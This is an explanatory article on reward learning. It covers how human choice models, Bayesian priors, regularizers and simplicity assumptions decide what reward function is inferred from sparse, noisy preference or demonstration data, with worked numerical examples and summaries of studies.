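# Human priors in reward learning: how assumptions fill the gaps left by sparse, noisy feedback

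## Why feedback does not settle what people value, and what a prior adds

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people value from what they do and choose. It produces a reward function, which gives each outcome, action or response a number for how good it is. Engineers use it when a goal is hard to write as a formula. Few people could write a formula for a polite answer or a comfortable car ride, but most can say which of two answers is more polite, and many can demonstrate a comfortable ride by driving.

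Preference learning infers a reward function from choices between alternatives. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers one from observed behaviour, such as recordings of an expert driver. It is called inverse because in ordinary reinforcement learning, a system starts with a reward function and learns to act in ways that collect as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000) gave IRL its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

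People mostly encounter the results of preference learning in chatbots. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline. People see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Developers use those picks to train a reward model, which estimates a reward function from human feedback, and then train the chatbot toward responses that the reward model scores highly. In their running example, from the PRISM dataset, a user asks who the South African president is. One system answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that, as of its last update, it is Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that political positions can change and that the user should check a current source. The rater prefers the second answer.

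When a person picks the more accurate of two answers, and that answer is also much longer and includes a caution, we can't tell from the choice which feature mattered. A reward function based on accuracy predicts this choice, and so does one based on length, but the two disagree when a long wrong answer is compared with a short correct one. Reward learning is full of such underdetermined problems, in which several reward functions fit the feedback equally well but disagree about new cases. Something other than the feedback has to decide between them, and something always does, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

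### How a choice becomes evidence

A pick is evidence about values only given some assumption about how values lead to picks. That assumed link is the human choice model. For comparisons the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options. If they are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one reward is higher by 1, that option has a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 2.2, a 90% chance. The log-odds of preferring A equal r(A) minus r(B). Training a reward model means searching for the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a response such as its length. The search is then, as Liu and colleagues note, ordinary logistic regression on the differences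 between the two responses' features.

The same idea stretches well beyond pairs. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost any human behaviour as a choice c from some set of options, and assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational:

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over all the options c′)

With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model again. A demonstration is a choice among all the routes the person could have taken. Switching a robot off is also a choice, between the robot stopping and continuing with whatever it was about to do. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person picks at random. As β grows without limit, the chance of a mistake approaches zero, and each pick becomes a hard constraint on the reward function. Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula by assuming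 only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. The formula is the most spread-out distribution, the one with maximum entropy, that fits this assumption.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, introduced maximum-entropy IRL, which arrives at a similar model from a different starting point. Many patterns of behaviour would match a demonstrator's averages, such as the share of motorway driving and the number of left turns. The method picks the most spread-out pattern that matches them, to avoid adding assumptions beyond the averages. When actions have predictable results, each route's probability is again proportional to the exponential of its reward. A later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles unpredictable results. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Gleave and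 Toyer (2022), called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the line from Daniel McFadden's 1974 logit model of consumer choice through maximum-entropy IRL to the methods that now train chatbots.

### A penalty is a prior

A choice model gives the probability of the feedback under each candidate reward function. To go the other way, from feedback to reward function, takes Bayes' rule:

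P(r | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | r) × P(r)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible we consider each candidate before seeing the feedback. Ramachandran and Amir put IRL into this form in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), using a small example to motivate it. An expert in some state keeps taking an action that leads back to the same state 40% of the time and to two other states 30% of the time each. The expert may like the first state, or may be trying to reach the second or third and return to the first only when the action fails. A single answer would hide that uncertainty, so they kept a probability distribution over all the candidates.

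Plenty of engineers never write down a prior. They add a regularizer, a penalty in the training objective that favours some solutions over others, usually with the aim of keeping weights small. The two turn out to be the same thing. Take logarithms of Bayes' rule, with the reward given by a list of weights w:

log P(w | feedback) = log P(feedback | w) + log P(w) + constant

Suppose the prior on each weight is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance v. Its logarithm is −w²/(2v) plus a constant, so the most probable weights maximize the fit minus the sum of w²/(2v) over all the weights. The subtracted sum is an L2 penalty, also known as weight decay, and it is heavier when the variance is smaller. A Laplace prior, whose density falls off as exp(−|w|/b), has logarithm −|w|/b plus a constant, which gives an L1 penalty on the weights' absolute sizes. The L2 penalty pulls less on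 a weight as it approaches zero, so weights end up small, whereas the L1 penalty pulls equally hard all the way down, so many weights end up at exactly zero.

A penalty on reward functions expresses a belief about what people value. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the adjustable L1 penalty in Ng and Russell's method, which favours reward functions that are non-zero in only a few states. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the expert's policy (the rule for what to do in each state) is optimal and fully known, this method returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior. Choi and Kim's 2011 paper *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave five more IRL algorithms the same kind of Bayesian interpretation, with each one's penalty as a prior and its measure of fit as a likelihood. Under this interpretation, maximum-entropy IRL has a uniform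 prior, and its special assumption is in its model of how the expert chooses actions.

The equivalence holds only for the most probable answer. A learner that keeps the whole distribution must decide how to use it. Ramachandran and Amir return the average. Choi and Kim object that the average includes infinitely many reward functions that contradict the behaviour, and they built a five-state chain to demonstrate the problem. Even with priors centred on the true rewards and data containing the optimal action in every state, the averaged reward function led to the wrong action in one state. With a uniform prior, it did so in two. The most probable reward function led to the right action in all five.

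### Twenty comparisons that cannot tell length from accuracy

The president example can be worked through with numbers. Suppose that a response has two features, length and accuracy, and that a rater makes 20 comparisons. In every comparison, the rater prefers the answer that is one unit longer and one unit more accurate. The reward is a weighted sum of length and accuracy, and both weights have Gaussian priors with mean zero. Three learners differ only in the variances of these priors, where a small variance means assuming that the feature matters little. The first learner has a smaller variance for length, the second has equal variances, and the third has a smaller variance for accuracy.

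| Prior variances (length, accuracy) | Fitted weights (length, accuracy) | Chance that a longer, more accurate answer wins | Chance that a longer, less accurate answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1.0 | 0.2, 2.0 | 90% | 14% |
| 0.55, 0.55 | 1.1, 1.1 | 90% | 50% |
| 1.0, 0.1 | 2.0, 0.2 | 90% | 86% |

In the first row, the longer, more accurate answer scores 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2 higher than the other, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 90% chance of being picked. If the longer answer is instead one unit less accurate than the other, the difference is 0.2 − 2.0 = −1.8, and the chance is 14%. All three learners explain the 20 picks equally well, and no test on more pairs of the same kind would distinguish them. On the new kind of pair, one learner favors the accurate answer, one gives each answer a 50% chance, and one favors the longer answer.

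This is because the data give information only about the sum of the two weights. At the best fit, each weight equals its variance × 20 × (1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the observed pick. The weights sum to about 2.2, and this total is split between them in proportion to their variances. For the even-handed learner, the 20 comparisons leave the full distribution over the difference between the weights unchanged.

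More comparisons of this kind make the learners' predictions more confident and push them further apart. With 200 unanimous picks instead of 20, the fit to the observed pairs rises to 98%, and the three predictions for the longer, less accurate answer move to 4%, 50% and 96%.

An L1 penalty is less stable here. If both weights have Laplace priors with scale b = 0.5, their sum again settles at 2.2, but every split between the two is equally good, from all length to all accuracy. If the scale for length drops to 0.49, the whole 2.2 goes to accuracy. A change of 0.01, which nobody would defend as a view about human values, determines the reward for long wrong answers.

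### What more data can repair

Adding 20 comparisons in which the shorter, more accurate answer beats the longer, less accurate one would settle this case. Accuracy is then the only feature all the winners share, and the fitted weight on length falls to zero under all three priors. The predicted chance that the longer, less accurate answer wins becomes 7%, 10% and 26%, so the learners still differ in how sure they are but agree on the winner. Whenever two features rise and fall together in a dataset, the remedy is to collect cases in which one is high and the other is low.

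Comparison feedback works only if someone thinks of the right pairs to compare. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning how strong preferences are, points out that rewards are comparable only between items connected by similar comparisons in the training data. If raters compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the data don't determine how the reward for a good poem compares with the reward for a good recipe.

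Some ambiguity remains no matter how much data of a given kind is collected. Adding 5 to every reward leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged, because the formula uses only differences between rewards. In IRL, a reward function that gives every state and action the same number makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell characterized all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, then used heuristics to choose among them, such as preferring the one under which the expert's policy outperforms the next-best policy by the widest margin. More demonstrations would not have helped, since their analysis already took the complete policy as known.

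*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups reward functions that would produce identical data, and does this for each source of data. Even unlimited data can identify only the right group, not the right reward function within it. The remaining ambiguity does no harm if every reward function in the group gives the same answer to the question it is being used to settle.

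Potential shaping is one harmless kind of ambiguity in the reward. It gives every place a score, then changes a robot's reward for each move by adding the score of the place it enters (discounted by one step) and subtracting the score of the place it leaves. Over a whole journey these changes cancel, except for the subtracted score of the starting point, which no action can change. The best behaviour therefore stays the same, although the reward numbers look quite different. Even unlimited demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational expert cannot reveal whether such shaping is present.

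Another kind of ambiguity does no harm until the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal chance. One reward function gives 1 for either room, and another gives 2 for A and 0 for B. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour. But if the robot moves to a building where the action always leads to B, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever an action's consequences differ between the training environment and the new one, then for any value, some reward function fits the training data perfectly and assigns the action that value. The reward learned for that action therefore depends on the learner's built-in biases. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads. The ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the current state and action, but that restriction is itself an assumption about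 what people value, though often a reasonable one.

They consider most data sources good enough if the learned reward is used only to find the best policy in the environment the data came from. Reward models for chatbots are seldom in that situation, because training the chatbot changes the responses they have to score.

A different kind of data can resolve ambiguity that more of the same data cannot. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that, for experts who follow an entropy-based choice model, demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments resolve the ambiguity, as do demonstrations under two different discount rates. In preference learning, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that estimate both an average reward for each response and a spread around it. Pairwise choices cannot determine both quantities, because doubling every average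 and every spread leaves all comparison probabilities unchanged. Both become identifiable when the data also include how likely a response is to clear each of two fixed quality thresholds. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that neither a prior, nor a larger model, nor more passively collected labels can by itself resolve uncertainty about how much attention a rater paid.

### Three places where assumptions enter

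The prior over reward functions is the most visible of the three, and a well-matched one can help a great deal. Choi and Kim ran simulated grid worlds in which they drew the true reward weights from a Gaussian and gave the learner ten short demonstrations. With 36 weights to learn, the estimates were 4.45 away from the truth under a uniform prior and 0.83 away under the correct Gaussian. Behaviour hardly changed, with the resulting policies falling short of the expert's by 0.13 and 0.16 respectively. With 576 weights, the Gaussian prior improved behaviour as well, cutting the shortfall from 1.06 to 0.40. Ramachandran and Amir found something similar in simulated adventure games, where a prior that linked the rewards of neighbouring states recovered them better than a uniform or a Gaussian one. Both experiments somewhat overstate how much priors would help with real people, because nobody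 knows the distribution that real people's rewards come from. Choi and Kim gave the learner the exact distribution they had drawn the true weights from, and Ramachandran and Amir designed their prior around how such games work.

Assumptions also enter through the human choice model. In the Boltzmann formula β and the reward appear only as a product, so a careful rater with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences can produce the same data, and β has to be fixed by assumption. The assumed noise also supplies the scale. If a rater picks A over B nine times in ten, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward difference of 2.2, whereas a rater who never slipped would reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons therefore carry more information than perfect ones, provided that the noise has exactly the assumed shape. Skalse's later Oxford thesis,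 *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), argues that no simple behavioural model will ever match people fully, so it matters how far a wrong model can distort the inferred reward. And if the learner must infer how the person plans as well as the reward, even complete knowledge of behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes.

The third place is the learner itself, through its form and its starting point. Its form determines which reward functions are possible. A model that measures length but not accuracy will attribute the rater's 20 picks to length, whatever its prior. In chatbot reward models, the features come from inside a language model, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong and Poupart, 2026) shows that this internal representation determines which responses the reward model can tell apart. The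 paper proves that the excess error splits into exactly two parts. One comes from distinctions the representation misses, and the other comes from judgments that no single scale can rank consistently, such as circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A richer representation reduces the first part but increases the second.

Rich representations also leave a lot of room for assumptions. The language model LLaMA 7B represents a response as a list of 4,096 numbers. When a weighted sum of those numbers is fitted to 3,000 comparisons, the weights can change in at least 1,096 independent directions without changing the fitted probability for any of those comparisons.

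The final weights in those directions depend on the initial weights. In the length-and-accuracy example with no penalty, each step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves both weights by the same amount, because the two features differ by the same amount in every pair. The gap between the weights therefore stays fixed throughout training. If both weights start at zero, the model always gives the longer, less accurate answer a 50% chance of being preferred. If the length weight starts 1.8 higher, that chance is 86%, the same as for the learner whose prior favoured length. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with one that produces a single score, so the initial weights already reflect what that model learned from its training text.

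### When the data lose to the prior

In reward learning, more data does not always correct a bad prior, though people who use Bayesian methods often expect it to. In the length-and-accuracy example, the data never provide evidence against the prior. A robotics study from 2020 offers a rare direct test of how strongly data correct a prior when they do provide such evidence.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to learn rewards from people's faces. Seventeen participants watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to smile or wince. The researchers trained a neural network to guess from video of a participant's face which of the three events had just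 happened. They then used its guesses to infer which of the six possible rankings of the events was right, without telling the learner which events were good or bad.

An appendix reports the results of starting the inference from six different priors. One was uniform, and the others concentrated probability on a single ranking, which was the correct one, its exact reverse, or a near miss that put the passenger first and swapped the two crashes. With enough observations, the inference recovered the true ranking in four of the six cases. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the six included the uniform prior and one that already favored the true ranking. The prior that put 90% on the near miss was the hardest to recover from.

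A prior that favours a near miss does more damage than one that favours the exactly reversed ranking, probably because participants' facial reactions to the roadblock and to the parked car looked much alike. The video therefore held plenty of evidence against the reversed ranking but little to separate the near miss from the truth. With 90% on the near miss and the remaining 10% shared equally among the other five rankings, the truth starts at 2%, or 45 to 1 behind. Closing that gap takes six observed events if each favours the truth by a factor of two, but almost 400 if each favours it by 1%.

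The test was small, and it replayed recorded reactions to a taxi whose behaviour never changed. Cui and colleagues expected the dynamics to differ if the taxi altered its driving as it learned. They also found that the inference reached the correct ranking faster when the video evidence had more weight relative to the prior. They recommended starting from a uniform prior unless there was a good reason for a lopsided one.

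## Preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour

A learner with no opinions about human values could still prefer simple explanations to complicated ones. Scientists routinely do this, and the prior seems about as uncontroversial as any. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded that this preference is not enough to work out what people value from what they do, at least when the learner must also work out how people make decisions.

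### Any reward function fits any behaviour

People forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, so a learner can't infer their values directly from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann represent everything between values and behaviour as a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function explain someone's behaviour if applying the planner to the reward function returns the policy the person actually follows.

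Suppose Nora always picks cake over fruit. She may just like cake, or she may care about her health but be short-sighted. Say cake gives her 3 points of pleasure now but takes away 4 points of health later, while fruit gives her 1 point of pleasure and does no harm. Fruit is then better for her, with a total of 1 compared with −1 for cake. But if she counts only a quarter of the later harm, cake seems worth 2 to her, and she picks it every time.

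Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any policy, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. If Nora's planner makes her pick cake no matter what she values, her choice is compatible with her valuing cake, fruit, illness or nothing at all. Observing her more doesn't help, because the theorem holds even when the learner knows what she would do in every situation. In Bayesian terms, the probability of her behaviour given a reward function is an average over planners, weighted by how plausible each planner is, so it is undefined without those weights.

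A helper that doesn't know Nora's reward function could try to play safe. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how little this achieves. The regret of a policy is the gap between the reward it collects and the most that any policy could have collected. For any policy π that the helper follows:

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over R and π′ of Regret(π′, R))

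Whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible. Suppose R is the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. The helper's policy falls somewhere in that gap. If it falls in the lower half, its regret under R is at least half the gap, and if it falls in the upper half, the same is true under −R, which swaps best and worst. Nora's behaviour rules out neither R nor −R, so the helper can do no better than a policy halfway between R's best and worst.

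### Three degenerate explanations and a flipped sign

Armstrong and Mindermann found that a preference for simplicity does not eliminate a planner that ignores Nora's values, even though such a planner seems contrived. They built three degenerate explanations that can fit any policy and are about as simple as explanations get. They also showed that reversing the sign of both parts of an explanation that fits gives another that fits equally well. Here are the three degenerate explanations for Nora, along with the short-sighted explanation and its reversal.

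| Explanation | How Nora chooses | What she values | What a helper would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner | Picks cake regardless of what she values | Nothing: every outcome gets 0 | Anything |
| Greedy planner | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Cake |
| Anti-greedy planner | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Fruit |
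| Short-sighted planner | Picks the higher total, counting a quarter of later effects | Fruit 1, cake −1 | Fruit |
| Short-sighted planner, signs flipped | Picks the lower total, counting a quarter of later effects | Cake 1, fruit −1 | Cake |

All five predict that Nora will pick cake, and they lead to three different ways of helping her.

The greedy explanation seems sensible for a single decision, where it just means that Nora likes cake. It becomes absurd when applied to the rest of her life. If she walks to the bakery every Monday and finds it closed, it implies that she receives a reward for each wasted trip. Under the indifferent and greedy explanations, she never makes a mistake, while under the anti-greedy one, everything she does is a mistake.

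### Why the shortest program does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. The usual simplicity prior based on this measure halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program.

Suppose someone has found the shortest program that specifies a planner and a reward function which together explain Nora's behaviour. Running the planner on the reward function gives her policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into any of the degenerate explanations. For the indifferent planner, those lines return the policy and set the reward to zero. For the greedy planner, they assign a reward of 1 to each action that matches the policy. Each degenerate explanation is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest explanation of any kind.

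Flipping the signs adds even less length, since it takes only two minus signs. It isn't clear which version would be shorter, since control engineers minimize cost functions, economists maximize utility functions, and neither group needs longer programs. Any small difference in length stays the same as data accumulate, because both versions predict the same behaviour.

Other measures of simplicity run into similar trouble. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem, because the indifferent planner is already fast and the greedy planner can be too. The greedy planner is slow if it has to run Nora's whole policy once for every available action to see which one earns the point. But if it can read the reward function's code, it can find the policy inside and run it once. Penalizing only the complexity of the reward function favours the indifferent planner, whose reward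 function is zero, and penalizing only the complexity of the planner favours the greedy and anti-greedy ones. Requiring both parts to be equally complex would exclude all three, but it would still allow combinations, such as a planner that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

### How far the argument reaches

Whether the conversions above take only a few more lines depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for Nora's true planner and reward function, and everything else takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions add at most an intuitively small number of bits. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify. This restriction weakens the argument only a little, because designing the special language would require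 already knowing what Nora values.

A bigger gap is in the claim that the true explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative arguments. One argument is that a true account of human bias would need a lot of detail. In one experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple theory of human rationality without finding one.

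The true explanation is therefore probably complicated, but it may be no more complicated than the shortest program for the same behaviour, which must also reproduce every effect of anchoring on every purchase. If brains work by planning toward rewards, that program might contain both the planner and the rewards. The degenerate explanations would then be a few lines longer, and under a prior that halves with every extra bit, an explanation 20 bits shorter is about a million times more probable. A simplicity prior might therefore happen to find the right explanation, but nobody could tell from behaviour that it had, and whether brains are built this way is a question for neuroscience.

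The same trick also seems to work against physics. A physicist could propose that the universe began empty and that the only law of nature is a list of everything that ever happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. For prediction, though, any of several equivalent explanations works equally well. A program can predict Nora's next snack without identifying her values, but a helper that is supposed to choose better than she does needs her reward function by itself.

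Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, so no engineer uses it directly as a penalty. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, noted that the proof is specific to this measure and doesn't clearly extend to other regularizers, but took it as a sign that they would fail too.

The extension to flipped signs is easy. L1 and L2 penalties depend only on the size of each weight, so they penalise weights of 2 and −2 equally. In the Boltzmann formula, someone with reward r and β = 1 behaves exactly like someone with reward −r and β = −1. Requiring β to be positive removes the problem, but it assumes that people pick better options more often than worse ones. This assumption is so natural that it is easy to overlook, and no set of observed choices could confirm it.

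### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann call claims of this sort normative assumptions. They concern what people value or what counts as a mistake, and behaviour alone cannot establish them. People make them constantly. Most of Nora's friends would agree that she didn't want to find the bakery closed, though her behaviour is equally compatible with her wanting it to be closed. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share priors that go beyond a preference for simplicity and were not learned from observation.

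People only partly share these priors. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study, participants disagreed about the rational response to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Any division of Nora's behaviour into values and mistakes therefore also depends on who makes it, including their culture and the way they were asked.

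In the comments on Armstrong's essay, Armstrong and a reader disagreed, without experimental evidence on either side, about how many such assumptions a learner would need. The reader thought a few obvious ones might be enough. For example, the reader had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing anyone, which ruled out any reward function that favoured stabbing. Armstrong agreed that rejecting a particular reward function is easy, but expected that, because there are so many, anyone who kept adding constraints until only good ones remained would end up writing the whole reward function by hand. Another reader suggested requiring a simple reward function and a planner that pursues it effectively, then noticed that this tends to select simple intermediate goals instead of final ones.

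A learner could also read what people have written about their values and biases. In a later essay, *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong argues that this does not escape the theorem by itself, because writing is behaviour too. If Nora writes that she wishes she ate more fruit, she may be sincere, or she may prefer cake and be saying what is socially expected. The learner needs some idea of what a preference is before it can use her sentence as evidence of one.

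Armstrong describes two ways this could turn out. In the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples, such as "this is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational", let the learner interpret everything else people have written. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. Anchoring, for instance, is formally very close to a taste and looks quite unlike hindsight bias. The learner would then classify the labelled examples correctly but misclassify new ones.

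Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, Nora might take the cake but still be pleased if a helper brought her fruit. A difference like this suggests that some bias affects one response more than the other. It doesn't show which response is more affected, so Martin expected the method to reduce the number of labels needed without eliminating them.

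Another possibility is to look inside the decision process, which Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but her algorithm would distinguish them. In the first case, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. In the second, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But this works only if an investigator already knows which part of the algorithm represents her chance of winning. Variable names might help to identify that part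 in a program, but neurons have no labels.

### What simplicity can do when the planner is known

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes that methods relying on behaviour alone must make strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour. Most IRL methods assume a planner. This rules out degenerate explanations and those that flip the reward's sign, leaving only the milder ambiguity between reward functions that would make that planner behave the same way. A preference for simplicity can be very effective at choosing between these reward functions.

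Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, studied agents whose goals change over time. An agent might explore for a while, get thirsty and head for water, then go home. They assume that it follows the maximum-entropy model, and that the learner knows how each action affects the environment. All the reward functions that fit a policy then have the form:

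r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ × E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

Here π_t(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s at time t, γ is the discount factor, and s′ is the next state. ν_t(s) is the value of being in state s at time t. The learner can choose these values freely, except that they must be zero after the last step, so a grid of 25 squares observed for 50 steps gives 1,250 free values. Choosing different values changes the rewards only by potential shaping, which doesn't affect which behaviour is optimal.

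Among these reward functions, the paper's first method looks for one that changes as few times as possible. It starts at the last time step and works backwards, checking whether a single reward function could explain the behaviour so far. When none can, it marks a switch and starts again from there. Each check only requires solving a set of linear equations. Extending each stretch as far back as possible never increases the total number of switches, so the method is guaranteed to find the minimum in polynomial time.

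This works because it is hard to explain several time steps with an unchanging reward function. With five possible actions per square, explaining one time step means satisfying 125 equations with 150 unknowns, which is easy. Explaining two steps with the same reward function means satisfying 250 equations with 175 unknowns, which is usually possible only if the rewards stayed the same. The answer is still not unique, since adding the same constant to every reward leaves the number of switches unchanged.

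Shehab and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents whose rewards changed five times. The results are averages over ten randomly generated sets of rewards. An agreement score of 1 means the method found exactly when the rewards changed, and 0 is what random guessing would achieve.

| Recorded journeys | Switches found | Agreement with the true times |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
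| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

Eight million journeys of 50 steps on a grid of 25 squares produce 400 million recorded moves. With fewer journeys, the estimated policy is less precise, so the method accepts any reward function within a wider margin of error, including simpler ones. A person whose goals changed five times would then seem to have changed goals less often.

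The second method assumes that the rewards are built from a few features whose importance varies over time. If each column of a table holds the rewards for one time step, the number of features needed is the table's rank, which is the number of linearly independent columns. Minimizing rank directly is very hard, so the researchers instead minimize the nuclear norm. This is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how much the table varies in each independent direction. Minimizing it encourages low rank much as an L1 penalty encourages zeros.

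To test whether the learned rewards would hold up elsewhere, the researchers learned them in an open grid and used them in a grid with walls. They scored the resulting behaviour by how well it predicted the journeys of an agent with the true rewards, where scores closer to zero are better. The low-rank method scored −1.252, against −1.250 for the true rewards. Repeating the behaviour from the open grid scored −1.285, and two earlier methods did worse, at −1.324 and −1.355. In a grid with sticky squares, the low-rank method again came closest to the true rewards. The comparison favoured the low-rank method, because the simulated rewards did consist of two features, as its prior assumed, and one of the earlier methods could not represent changing rewards. Still, the results are good evidence that a correct structural assumption can improve predictions in new environments when the planner is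 also correct.

Researchers must also choose what counts as simple. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) reports starting with a uniform prior, then finding it more useful to favour reward functions that are zero for most transitions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also uses sparsity as a proxy for simplicity, because it takes less to specify rewards for a few transitions than for all of them. But this treats zero as special. Adding 5 to every reward is harmless, yet it makes a sparse reward function completely dense.

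Other assumptions about structure can also narrow the set of possible rewards. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, consider rewards that depend on a sequence of stages, such as a robot that earns a reward for reaching an office only after it has collected the coffee. They prove that, given an upper limit on the number of stages, a finite amount of information about an optimal policy identifies the reward structure, up to versions that the policy cannot distinguish. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a result from van der Laan and colleagues that the exact reward function can be recovered if the learner knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. This condition fixes the zero point with outside knowledge instead of a preference for sparsity.

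If Nora is short-sighted and the learner assumes she isn't, all of these methods would wrongly return a simple reward function that ranks cake highest. More data would make the learner more confident in that function, and the helper would keep serving her cake. Simplicity can select among the reward functions that fit a given planner, but choosing the planner requires a judgment about which of Nora's choices are mistakes.

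## Assuming how people turn values into choices

To measure how much a wrong choice model harms reward learning, researchers need to know people's true values and biases. They can't instruct a volunteer to be short-sighted but otherwise rational, or look up a volunteer's true reward function to check what a learner inferred, so Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people in *Human irrationality*.

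A rational planner can find the value V(s) of every state s by repeating one calculation, the Bellman update, until the values stop changing:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

For each action a, the formula adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of whatever comes after, then averages this sum over the possible next states s′. It then keeps the highest average. Chan and colleagues changed one part of the formula at a time to model eight kinds of irrational person, three of them short-sighted.

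| Part altered | New rule | Bias it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Choose better actions more often, but not always (the Boltzmann model) | Random slips |
| Outcome probabilities | Raise each probability to a power, then rescale | Misjudging one's control over chance |
| Outcome probabilities | Inflate the probability of good outcomes, or of bad ones | Optimism or pessimism |
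| Size of rewards | Compress large rewards and change the weight on losses | Loss aversion, insensitivity to scale |
| Adding up rewards | Count the best moment instead of the total | Neglect of duration |
| Weight on the future | Lower the discount factor, look only a few steps ahead, or discount steeply at first and gently later | Short-sightedness |

### Why a known bias can reveal more than good judgment

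The first experiment used 20 small random environments, with 64 candidate reward functions and up to 30 recorded moves. The learner knew exactly which bias the simulated person had and how strong it was. For every one of the eight biases except the altered sense of gains and losses, at least one strength let the learner infer the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the experiment doesn't show that irrationality usually helps.

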